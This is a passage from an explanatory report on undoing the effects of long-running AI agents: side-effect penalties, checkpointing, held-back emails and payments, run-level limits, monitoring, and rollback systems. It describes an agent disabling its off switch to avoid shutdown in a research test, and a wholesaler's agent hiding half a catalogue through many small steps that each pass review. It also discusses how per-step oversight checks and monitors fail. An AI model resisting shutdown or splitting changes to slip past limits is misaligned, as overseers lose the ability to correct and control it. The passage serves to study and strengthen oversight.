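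But Budolfson doubts that anyone could find the best setting in advance, since nobody knows what it is like to live with that much pain and that much money. He advises the man to keep going until he can tell he has passed the best setting, then stop.

### What changes if each step can be undone

Under Quinn's rules, someone who follows this advice ends up slightly past the best setting and can't go back. Suppose instead that the man can move the dial down one setting at any time by returning $10,000. He can then go past the best setting, notice, and return to it. This is an advantage of reversible steps, because nobody has to know the right stopping point beforehand.

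He may never use it, though. At setting 1,000, moving down one setting costs $10,000 and brings no relief that he can feel. He went up the dial by comparing neighbouring settings, and he stays at the top because he still compares them that way. To come down, he has to compare 1,000 with a much lower setting and commit to going all the way there. The wholesaler's reviewer has the same problem on day 60, since making ten obscure products visible again probably wouldn't bring back a single customer.

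The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in climate policy. A small increase in British aviation taxes could close a regional airport and put people out of work while making almost no difference to the climate.

The man can also lose the ability to go back. If he can undo each step for only 30 weeks, and realizes at setting 300 that 200 was better, he can get back only to 270. If he has already spent the money, he can't go back at all. The wholesaler's expired table and the suppliers' printed labels were the same kinds of obstacle.

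Quinn's man can at least try every setting each week. A reviewer who sees only the latest change can't make that comparison.

### Relative reachability

AI researchers faced the same choice of comparison when they tried to stop agents from damaging their surroundings. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way.

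Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty depends on how the current state differs from a baseline state:

total reward = task reward − β × d

The number β determines how much the penalty matters. The difference d is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where

- N is the number of possible states, and the sum Σ covers each such state s,
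- R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. If outcomes are certain and the shortest way takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If there is no way, R is 0.

Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach count as zero, so the penalty is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each state.

The table applies this to one state in the sum, s, in which the wholesaler uses its old product codes. In the baseline, which is what would have happened without the agent, the old codes are still in use, so R(baseline; s) is 1. On day 10, going back takes five steps: restoring the codes, switching three programs and moving the stock count.

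| Day | Steps back | Loss if γ = 0.9 | Loss if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 35 | No exact way back | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 1, the penalty applies only when going back is impossible. With γ = 0.9, it increases with the number of steps needed to go back. But the formula ignores any drawback of those steps other than the time they take, a gap Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

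They also tested a simpler penalty for making it hard to return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after the first irreversible change, so an agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. In one test, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and any push made an exact return impossible and so incurred the full penalty. The agent therefore took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved out. An operator who checks only whether a run is still fully reversible has a similar problem, because after one irreversible step the answer stays "no" however much more damage the agent does.

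### Three possible baselines

The result also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three in small simulated worlds made of squares.

The first baseline was the starting state. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The starting state could not be restored once the customer ate the sushi, so an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt. With the other two baselines, the agent left the sushi alone.

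The second baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In another test, the agent got a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The rescue counted as a change because the vase was broken in the baseline. With γ below 1, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. With γ = 1, it could leave the vase safe without a penalty, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible.

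The third was the state that would result if the agent did nothing at this step. It avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in these tests.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | All changes since the start, whoever made them | Preventing or reversing other people's changes |
| Doing nothing since the start | Everything the agent has caused, including other people's reactions | Cancelling the agent's own good results |
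| Doing nothing at this step | What this step adds | Ignoring damage that would also happen if the agent did nothing now |

The last baseline also has problems. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

Effects that appear later are also easy to miss. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline for the next step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the predicted future if the agent acts with the predicted future if it doesn't.

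The wholesaler's table expires on day 31. The agent does nothing that day, so a comparison with doing nothing shows no change. To count the lost table against the decision to replace the codes, the comparison on day 1 would have needed a prediction covering at least the next thirty days.

### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, adapted this approach. Their penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

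penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could still do at goal i after it takes action a or does nothing in state s. The goals don't have to include what the designers really want, because a broken machine gets in the way of many goals. In the researchers' small test worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough.

The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could disable its off switch without a penalty, since staying on lets it achieve more.

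Comparing one step at a time can still go wrong. In one test, the agent would shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. At the first step, disabling the switch differed little from waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second. In an example where staying on was the only other goal, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1. With the researchers' default settings, comparing it with shutting down would have given a penalty of 250. The version of the agent that couldn't predict later effects failed this test. A reviewer makes a similar mistake by approving a step today because the agent could take it tomorrow anyway.

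An agent can also make a large change through many small steps that each stay under a limit. Splitting a change up this way is a more serious problem for limits than for penalties. If nothing else is changing, the relative reachability penalties for the steps add up to at least the penalty for the whole change, so the agent can't lower its penalty by splitting. A limit on each step doesn't restrict the total, which is how the wholesaler's agent could hide half the catalogue.

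Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Several overseers score each proposed action against a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a person. The method then adjusts how cautious the agent must be to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

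This approach still compares one step at a time, and it controls the rate of bad outcomes instead of the total. A target of 1% allows about 100 bad outcomes in 10,000 actions. The approach also depends on somebody recognizing a bad outcome, and each of the 60 proposals to hide products looked fine.

### Reviewing the latest change and the total

A human reviewer can compare each step with several baselines, as long as the agent isn't rewarded for keeping the total low. The bad incentives arise when an agent's reward depends on the comparison.

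The table shows what the wholesaler's reviewer could see on day 40, with invented figures.

| | This request | Agent's total since the start, if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Products hidden | 10 | 400 of 2,000 |
| Share of last year's sales | 0.05% | 2% |
| Regular customers who bought any of them | 6 of 500 | 190 of 500 |
| Work to undo | 1 minute | 40 minutes, plus winning back lost customers |

The first column gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. In the second column, the effect on sales still looks harmless, but the hidden products matter to more than a third of regular customers. The reviewer can see that effect on customers only if someone has measured it.

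An approval procedure could work like this:

1. Keep the saved copy of the starting state for the whole run.
2. Set a limit on the total change, such as 200 hidden products, at which the agent has to pause for a full review. This doesn't have to be the best stopping point, which nobody knows yet. The owner can raise the limit after learning something new, but not just because the next step is small.
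3. Show the latest change and the total change with every request. Calculate the total by comparing the current state with the starting state, because adding up the requests counts a product twice if the agent hid it, made it visible and hid it again.
4. List other people's changes separately. If the total includes them, the agent or reviewer could lower it by reversing a colleague's work.
5. Ask the reviewer whether to approve this step, and whether they would have approved the whole total as one proposal on day 1.
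6. If the answer to the second question is no, pause the agent. Compare the current state with several earlier ones, such as those on days 10, 20 and 30, and decide on the whole return at once. Keep legitimate later work.
7. If the owner accepts the current state as the new normal, record the date and the reason, and keep showing the change since the original start.

The reviewer may get used to a growing total, just as the scientists Pauly described got used to smaller stocks. So someone who hasn't seen the earlier requests should occasionally answer the second question.

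It is harder to show what would have happened without the agent, because nobody can observe it. The wholesaler could estimate this roughly by keeping the agent away from one part of the business, such as a branch with its own catalogue. If customers leave the other branches but not that one, the hidden products are a likely cause. If they leave that branch too, the cause is probably something else, and making the products visible again may not help.

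## Choosing when to save, pause and release effects

A limit of 200 hidden products would stop the wholesaler's agent in time for a review. The reviewer also needs a good copy to restore, and the change must not have reached too many people outside the company. The operator has to arrange both while the run is still going well.

### How often to save

Saving an agent's state more often takes more time but reduces the work lost when something fails. In 1974 J. W. Young worked out the interval between saves that minimizes the total time lost. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. Let C be the time one save takes, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between saves.

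1. Between two failures the system saves M/T times, which takes C × M/T.
2. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the system has to redo T/2 of work.
3. The total, C × M/T + T/2, is smallest when its two parts are equal. That gives T = √(2 × C × M).

If a save takes 2 minutes and something fails every 400 minutes on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 400) = 40 minutes.

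| Interval (minutes) | Saving, per failure | Redoing work, per failure | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 200 | 4 | 100 | 104 |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds only ten minutes per failure. This tolerance is useful because the failure rate can be hard to estimate, as *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) points out. The formula assumes that the failure rate and the time per save stay constant, and that a save takes much less time than the average gap between failures.

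Saves have become much faster. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) describes a system that stores only what has changed since the last save, so each save takes milliseconds. If a save takes 10 milliseconds, Young's formula gives an interval of about 22 seconds between saves. With saves this fast, the operator can save before every action that might do damage.

*TideSand* (2026), a system for running many agents on shared computers, chooses when to save in a similar way. It saves only before tool calls that might overload the machine, and only if the save is expected to be short compared with a typical call. It also saves while the model is still generating its next action, so the agent waits less.

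### Errors that surface late

Young's formula assumes that somebody notices a failure at once. That is reasonable for a crash but not for a wrong box size, which may go unnoticed until a customer complains. If the agent enters a wrong value and nobody notices for ten days, every save from those ten days contains it. The wholesaler needs a save from before the error, so it must keep saves for more than ten days.

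The system has to keep its saves for much longer than ten days if that is only the average time an error takes to surface. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) calculates the risk that an error is older than every remaining save. It mainly uses an exponential distribution, in which most errors surface fairly soon and a few take very long. With an average of ten days, about 37% of errors take more than ten days to surface, 5% more than thirty, and 1% more than 46.

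If the wholesaler saved the catalogue every 40 minutes and kept every save for 46 days, it would have to store 1,656 saves. It could instead keep all 36 from the last day and one from each of the 45 days before. Restoring the whole catalogue from an old save would discard weeks of good work, so old saves are mainly useful for looking up individual values.

Returning to a clean checkpoint works only if the time between silent errors is long compared with the time it takes to find them. If the agent entered a wrong value every 400 minutes, the catalogue would accumulate about 36 errors in ten days, and almost every save would contain at least one.

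Researchers disagree about whether late discovery should also change the interval. According to Saxena and colleagues, the best interval is slightly longer than the delay, so the wholesaler would save once every ten days. Aupy and colleagues prove that, for exponentially distributed errors, the delay doesn't affect the best interval, because it adds the same loss to every error however often the system saves. Aupy and colleagues seem to be right, because the formula of Saxena and colleagues rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals and so omits this loss whenever the interval is longer than the delay.

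Aupy and colleagues also propose checking the state just before saving it. If the check finds every error, the last save is always good, so the operator never has to go back further. But real checks miss some errors. For example, a program that compares box sizes with the original catalogue won't find a wrong price that the agent had permission to change.

The operator can also try to find errors sooner. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent system in which a second model reviews the run on a schedule and when the agent asks for help. The scheduled reviews can reveal problems the agent hasn't recognized.

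### Holding back messages, payments and deletions

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall a sent email, so the operator may want to delay effects outside its own systems. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The paper's software lets the agent make the bookings immediately, because the software can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole group of actions has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

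They tested this with a workflow in which the agent asked to send an email and the workflow then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated information. They tested each method on 500 emails that should not have gone out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send at once, compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
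| Hold until the group succeeds | 0 |
| The same, but with email in the wrong class of action | 300 |

Every method still delivered all 500 valid emails in a separate test. Two older ways of holding messages also sent no invalid ones, though they needed more code for each tool. The test covers only cases where part of the software reports a failure before the release. If every step succeeds but the email contains the wrong price, the software will send it unless the operator has added a content check.

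*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check for the task as a whole. The software holds the agent's file changes in a private copy and its messages in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it examines all the pending changes and messages, along with the earlier results each one came from. In one test case, a cleanup command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to edit but would have deleted an unusually large number of files. The software counted the planned deletions and cancelled them all.

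The researchers built 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented the effect in 14 workflows and detected it in another 5 only after it had happened. Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the results don't show how much harm it would prevent in ordinary use.

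When a reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, about 23% longer. A busy manager could easily take hours to approve a request. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

The wholesaler can hold effects back with ordinary tools:

| Effect | How the agent leaves it | What releases it | Price of waiting |
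|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a supplier | A draft | A clerk reviews the drafts each afternoon | Replies come up to a day later |
| Deleting a product | Hidden, with its record intact (soft deletion) | Automatic deletion after 60 days | The old data take up storage |
| Payment | Prepared but not authorized | A manager approves it | Some early-payment discounts are lost |
| New product codes | Visible only inside the company | The owner approves the codes | Suppliers keep printing the old ones |

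A delay helps only if somebody might discover a mistake before it ends. Holding every email for an hour achieves little if nobody looks at the drafts. A held message can also become outdated, so the agent should recheck its facts just before release. The email tool should report the message as waiting, not sent, or the agent may plan as if the recipient had already read it.

### Limits on the whole run

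An agent must release some effects to be useful, and each one makes going back a little harder, so the operator can set limits on the run as a whole. The values here are only examples, and there seems to be no published evidence on where to set them.

| What to limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of undoing the run | 40 hours of work | Nobody new may start using the results |
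| Uses of the results that nobody has reviewed | 10 | The agent pauses while a clerk reviews them |
| Time since the last successful test restore | 7 days | The agent stops changing records until somebody runs a test |

The time needed to undo changes can jump, so the operator has to estimate it before a step. On day 10, undoing the wholesaler's new codes would take 13 hours, and each supplier that starts printing them adds about 6. Under a 40-hour limit, four suppliers may start, which brings the total to 37 hours. A fifth would bring it to 43, so the owner has to decide whether the codes are final before that supplier starts. The estimate should also include expiry dates, such as that of the table of old codes.

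The limit on unreviewed uses is needed because the estimate of how long it would take to switch back can be wrong. A program nobody has examined might take an hour or a month. Logs miss some uses, so the real number is probably higher than the recorded one, which is a reason to set this limit low.

Test restores matter because a restore can appear to work and still leave the system unusable. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted agent failures three times each. After Git's usual restore commands, the typical workspace still differed from the original in 73 places, and the agent couldn't continue its work in any of the 15 trials. When the restore also deleted leftover files, the agent could continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because of file permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. With Cordon's rollback, the agent could continue in all 15.

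Ordinary permission software can't enforce limits like these, because it checks each request without a record of earlier ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes software that keeps a record of the session. Besides allowing or refusing an action, it can pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action's details, postpone it, or roll back an earlier action. At the 40-hour limit, for instance, the wholesaler could remove the agent's permission to contact suppliers but let it keep correcting product descriptions. Tallam tested the core of the decision software, but not a complete system with a working agent.

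### Violations that come from the sequence

Lotfi and Karim (2026) also argue, in *Securing Agentic AI*, that checking single actions isn't enough. In one of their examples, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges. Each is justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation. In another, an agent that manages a mobile network gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Every change passes its own check, but the network still misses a required recovery time.

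This vision paper calls for software that checks an agent's whole run against written rules, but it reports no experiments. The wholesaler had no rule about how many products the agent could hide, so this kind of check would have found nothing wrong.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, try to predict violations before they happen. Their method works as follows:

1. After each action, the software records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether the latest action is reversible.
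2. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Sending something out irreversibly after reading sensitive data counts as a violation.
3. From past runs, the software estimates how often agents move from each level to each other level, separately for four types of task.
4. During a new run, it calculates the chance of a violation within the next few steps and raises an alarm if the chance is too high.

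The evaluation used 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks, with 72 runs held back for testing. The software flagged 94.7% of the runs with a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each action separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing that model the last three actions helped it catch slightly more violations but also led to more false alarms.

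The type of task almost determines the outcome, so these results are less impressive than they look. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157. An operator who flagged every communication and data-handling run without looking would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The software's main advantage over this rule is that it can show when to step in.

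The labels are also doubtful because the rules are based on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote. An email that left out all the sensitive data could therefore still count as a leak, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge.

The model also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs forever, because a violation is the only state that an agent in the model can never leave. Real agents don't run forever, because they stop when they finish their tasks.

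The method keeps the highest values so far for data and tools but only the latest action's value for reversibility, so it doesn't measure whether a run is still recoverable. If an agent sends an irreversible email and then reads a file, the record goes back to "reversible". An operator could use the same kind of prediction to estimate, for example, the chance that the work needed to undo a run will exceed 40 hours within the next week, but would first need an estimate of that work that accumulates over the run.

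### Agents that learn to return

Before agents ran on language models, researchers tried to make agents consider whether they could return to an earlier state when choosing what to do. The problem arose with robots that learn by trial and error, because many learning methods assumed that a robot could always get from any state to any other. That assumption fails if, for example, a robotic helicopter crashes.

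In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let an agent explore only if it had at least a chosen probability of returning home whenever it was recalled. They tested this in a simulation of a Mars rover that could drive down steep slopes but not back up. Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with no requirement, requiring a 98% chance of return let the rover learn more than twice as much about the terrain, and loosening the requirement to 70% let it learn about eleven times as much.

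They also show that an action can't be classed as safe or unsafe by itself, because the same action can be part of a safe plan and an unsafe one. Even when a way back exists, going further may be unsafe if there are two possible routes and the agent can't tell which one is open. Checking whether any safe plan exists can take impractically long, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) similarly lets an agent enter only states from which it can get back to ones it already knows to be safe.

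In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to do a task and to undo it. A "forward policy" chooses actions for the task, and a "reset policy" chooses actions that lead back to the start. Before each forward action, the reset policy estimates how likely it is to return to the start after that action. If the estimate is too low, the agent skips the action and goes back instead.

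In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the agent eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. In a running task beside a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. But the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats every reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass.

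Later work dealt more directly with states that allow no return. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) dropped the assumption that the environment is reversible and studied when a learning agent should ask a person to step in. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested several methods, including *Leave no Trace*, in simulations with a trap. With the largest inescapable trap, *Leave no Trace* and another method that learns to reset itself ended up in it almost every time. They never got stuck in a version that looked the same but allowed escape. One newer method, which plans ahead with a learned model of the world, eventually learned to cross the trap safely.

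Even a small risk of getting trapped at each step adds up over a long run. Agents did well when someone regularly put them back at the start, but this was in a simulation, which, unlike a business, can always be reset from outside.

Developers of language-model agents now mostly save and restore states from outside the agent. According to *AgentRewind*, such methods exist for web browsing and for agents with structured tools, among others. They work without the agent having to learn from failures first, but they can restore only what somebody has saved.

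### How each measure fails

| Measure | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The error is older than the oldest save | Every saved copy contains the same wrong value |
| Checkpoints | The save leaves out part of the state | After a test restore, the agent refers to files that are missing or different |
| Holding effects back | A tool bypasses the outbox | A supplier answers an email that is still marked as waiting |
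| Holding effects back | Only some of the released effects go through | A customer has a confirmation but no booking |
| Holding effects back | Reviewers stop reading | Approvals take seconds even for long batches |
| Limit on undo cost | The estimate misses users of the result | A trial undo takes far longer than estimated |
| Limits in general | The owner keeps raising them | The record shows several increases and no new information |
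| Predicting violations | The agent does a type of task the model hasn't seen | Violations happen without an alarm |
| Learned return | The agent meets a new kind of trap | Its estimate of getting back is high, but the return fails |

Incomplete saves are easy to overlook. *Safe to Resume?* examined 12 systems for saving agents and found that some save the conversation and task progress but not the agent's working files. When an operator restores such a save, the agent returns to an earlier point in its task, but its files still include any changes made since then.

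Several of these failures stay hidden until somebody needs to restore an earlier state. The wholesaler can look for them by planting a harmless mistake, such as a wrong box size on a slow-selling product, while a clerk stands by to correct any orders. The average time until somebody notices, over several trials, gives a rough idea of how long to keep saves. The clerk can then try to find the right value in the oldest remaining save.

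## Undoing a long run in practice

Suppose that by day 20 the wholesaler's staff keep shipping the wrong products, because many of the new codes differ by a single digit. The owner wants the old codes back. The saved table still exists, but loading it at once would break three programs and leave the warehouse unable to read the suppliers' new labels. A safer undo has six steps:

1. Stop the agent and anything else that could repeat the mistake.
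2. Establish which results are wrong.
3. Trace what used them.
4. Choose a way back for each affected item.
5. Try it on a copy, then carry it out.
6. Check that the error is gone and that later work is still there.

### Stopping the agent and finding the mistake

To stop an agent fully, the operator has to cancel its scheduled wakings, hold the messages in its outbox and pause other agents that use its results. Otherwise an agent may put the new codes back while a clerk is removing them. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), the paper that introduced sagas, applies the same rule to a task with several parallel parts, requiring the system to stop every part before it compensates for any of them.

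The operator should also save the present state, including the mistake, in case the undo goes wrong, and extend the retention period of any record that is about to expire.

The search for the mistake usually starts from a symptom, such as a wrongly shipped box, and works backward. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* splits this search into two stages. A model picks the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause, then compares the saved states in that stretch and chooses the latest one without the problem, which keeps the most good work. A person can search the same way, then follow the dependency graph forward from the mistake.

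### Four ways back

| Method | What happens to later work | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | It disappears unless somebody copies it across | Nobody else has changed the system since a good save, and nothing important has left it |
| Compensate, newest action first | It stays, but may still rely on the mistake | The actions affected outsiders, and each has a counteraction that works |
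| Remove the wrong actions and re-run what used them | It stays, with corrections where needed | Much good work used the mistake, and the records are nearly complete |
| Repair forward from the present state | It stays | The errors are few and known, or other people need the present state |

One undo can combine several of these, because the best method for a file may be useless for a supplier.

### Restoring a checkpoint

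A case from *AgentRewind* shows how much the choice can matter. An agent had to repair a software library for astronomy and then list some image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. A wrong setting in the listing program could overwrite the broken files with valid ones. The researchers tried three ways of recovering from failures:

- Repairing forward, the agent made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
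- Starting over brought back the original files but discarded the repaired library. After 26 restarts, the agent met 8 requirements.
- Returning to the checkpoint just before the listing program kept both the repairs and the originals. The agent met all 10.

Across 82 engineering tasks, the ability to return to a checkpoint raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. But a partial restore can be worse than none. When the system restored the agent's working text but not its files, the success rate was only 43.9%, presumably because the agent no longer knew why its files had changed.

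*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* also covers what the agent should remember afterwards. Its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, keeps general lessons and a history of earlier attempts but removes claims about the current state. After the wholesaler's undo, for example, "the catalogue uses the new codes" is no longer true, although "twelve suppliers print the new codes" still is.

On a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without any recovery method. Restoring states alone raised this to 69.4%, and keeping lessons alone raised it to 70.5%. The full method, which does both, reached 76.8%. Averaged over three benchmarks, it beat the best alternative by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

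In these tests the agent worked in its own folder or simulated world, with no colleagues changing the same files. The tests therefore don't show how much later work a restore would destroy in a business.

### Compensating in reverse order

Compensation can leave other people's work in place if it reverses only the saga's own change instead of restoring the old value. Garcia-Molina and Salem illustrate this with airline seats. Suppose a flight has 50 bookings and a saga adds one, making 51. Two other passengers then book, making 53. If the saga fails, its compensation has to subtract one, leaving 52. Writing back 50 would erase the other two bookings.

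A system can save its progress between steps. If a step then fails, the system can compensate only for the steps finished since the last save, rather than for every finished step, and continue from there. This avoids discarding a week of good steps because the last one failed.

The order of compensation is less strict when parts of a saga run in parallel. If one part has read data written by another, Garcia-Molina and Salem don't require the system to compensate for the reader first. They also don't require it to compensate for work outside the saga that used the data. So even if every compensation works, an operator still needs to know who used a result.

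Zhai and colleagues adapt the idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their "earliest-conflict rollback" rule works as follows:

1. Go through the agent's compensable and irreversible actions from the oldest, and find the first that conflicts with the new instruction.
2. Undo that action and everything after it, as far as possible.
3. Cut the agent's working text back to the same point and make a new plan.

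They prove that no other cut-off point costs less, assuming that exactly reversible actions never conflict with the new instruction and that going back further never makes compensation cheaper or reduces wasted work.

The last assumption is safe, but the other two can fail. Suppose the wholesaler's agent replaced the codes on day 1 and emailed the suppliers about them on day 14. If the owner now asks for the old codes, the rule goes back only to the email, because it doesn't check actions labelled reversible. The agent then has to restore the codes as a new task. Going back further can also take less work if restoring one saved copy replaces twenty separate compensations. The proof compares only cut-off points, so it leaves out the option of removing one wrong action and keeping the good work that followed.

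Zhai and colleagues tested the rule in a set of 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, with 144 runs per method:

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Finished steps thrown away | Text processed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Keep everything and repair forward | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

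A restart threw away 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, with no significant difference in quality, though the rule needed more computing. But the test favoured the rule, because the new instruction always arrived immediately after the first action it contradicted, when there was hardly anything to undo. In a further test with a scripted stand-in for the model, the instruction sometimes came after all the costly actions. In those cases the rule threw away 2.10 steps and a restart 7.67, less than four times as many. Mistakes in a month-long run may be weeks old, so the cases with a late instruction are probably more relevant to the wholesaler.

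### Who finds the counteraction?

Undoing a long run requires knowing which action counters which. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that plans a whole task for a team of agents and pairs each operation with a compensating one. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that the system relies on a language model to find these pairs and can get stuck making new plans when something unexpected happens.

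RAC sits between an agent and its tools and logs every call. If a call fails, RAC tries it again or looks for an alternative. If neither works, ordinary software works backward through the log from the newest call and compensates for each one. Developers can list compensating actions in advance, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and RAC uses a model to find any that are missing.

In simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97% of cases. Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. RAC succeeded in 8 of 9 runs, SagaLLM in 4 and an ordinary agent in none. In one test without limits, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

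These results are tentative, because each task had only three runs and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, didn't solve the problem either. In one of the added tasks, the agent had to cancel two flight bookings after a third had failed, and all the systems using GPT-5.4 failed this task in all three runs.

Kang and colleagues briefly describe STRATUS, which also keeps a stack of executed actions. It makes repairs in limited batches and saves a checkpoint for each. It uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep a batch, and a separate "undo agent" can reverse it.

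The systems differ in how far they can reach:

| System | What it can restore |
|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The agent's working text and the files in its folder |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | The agent's working text, a simulated world or the files in its folder |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | The working text, plus outside effects for which a tool has a counteraction |
| STRATUS | The system it is repairing, as far as its changes have inverses |
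| SagaLLM and RAC | Effects for which a tool has a counteraction, including outside ones |

The results above come from simulated tools, benchmark tasks and separate workspaces. A simulated airline accepts a cancellation whenever its software allows one, but a real airline may have closed the booking.

### Removing the mistake and re-running what used it

Security researchers have long faced a similar problem. If an intruder changed a server three weeks ago, restoring a backup from before the attack removes the intruder's changes but also three weeks of everyone else's work. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe a system from 2010 called Retro that tries to rebuild the state as if the attack had never happened:

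1. During normal use, Retro logs what each program reads and writes, and saves the files at intervals.
2. After an attack, an administrator identifies the intruder's first action. Retro restores the files that this action changed and removes it from the history.
3. Retro finds later actions that used those files. If the part an action used is the same as before, it leaves the result alone.
4. Otherwise it runs the action again with the corrected input, then checks whatever used the new result.

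The check in step 3 saves a great deal of work. In one attack, the intruder changed the administrator's password in a file that many programs read. The check reduced the number of processes Retro had to repair from 430 to one, because the other users' entries were unchanged.

Retro recovered from all ten attacks in the tests without losing legitimate work or leaving part of the attack behind. Six recoveries needed no help from a person, two needed a confirmation, and two needed somebody to redo some work by hand. An older system, Taser, could be set to follow dependencies more or less broadly. On six of these attacks, its broadest setting undid some legitimate work every time, and its narrowest setting missed part of the attack four times.

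With Retro, a conference website ran 35% slower on one processor core and produced 4 GB of logs a day. The most demanding workloads ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB a day, enough to fill a 2 TB disk in about two weeks.

Retro works on one machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that extends it to several machines. Course notes from the University of Washington list another system, Warp (2011), under the topic of replaying history with different code. An operator could similarly correct an agent's instruction and re-run only the steps that used it.

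Re-running an agent is less predictable than re-running an ordinary program, but even an ordinary program can produce a different result the second time. After Retro removed an intruder's account, re-creating a legitimate user's account would have given her a different identification number, and Retro would have had to redo her whole session. The researchers therefore made Retro try the old number first. Similarly, an operator can keep an agent's old answer and ask for a new one only if the old one is no longer valid.

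### Repairing forward

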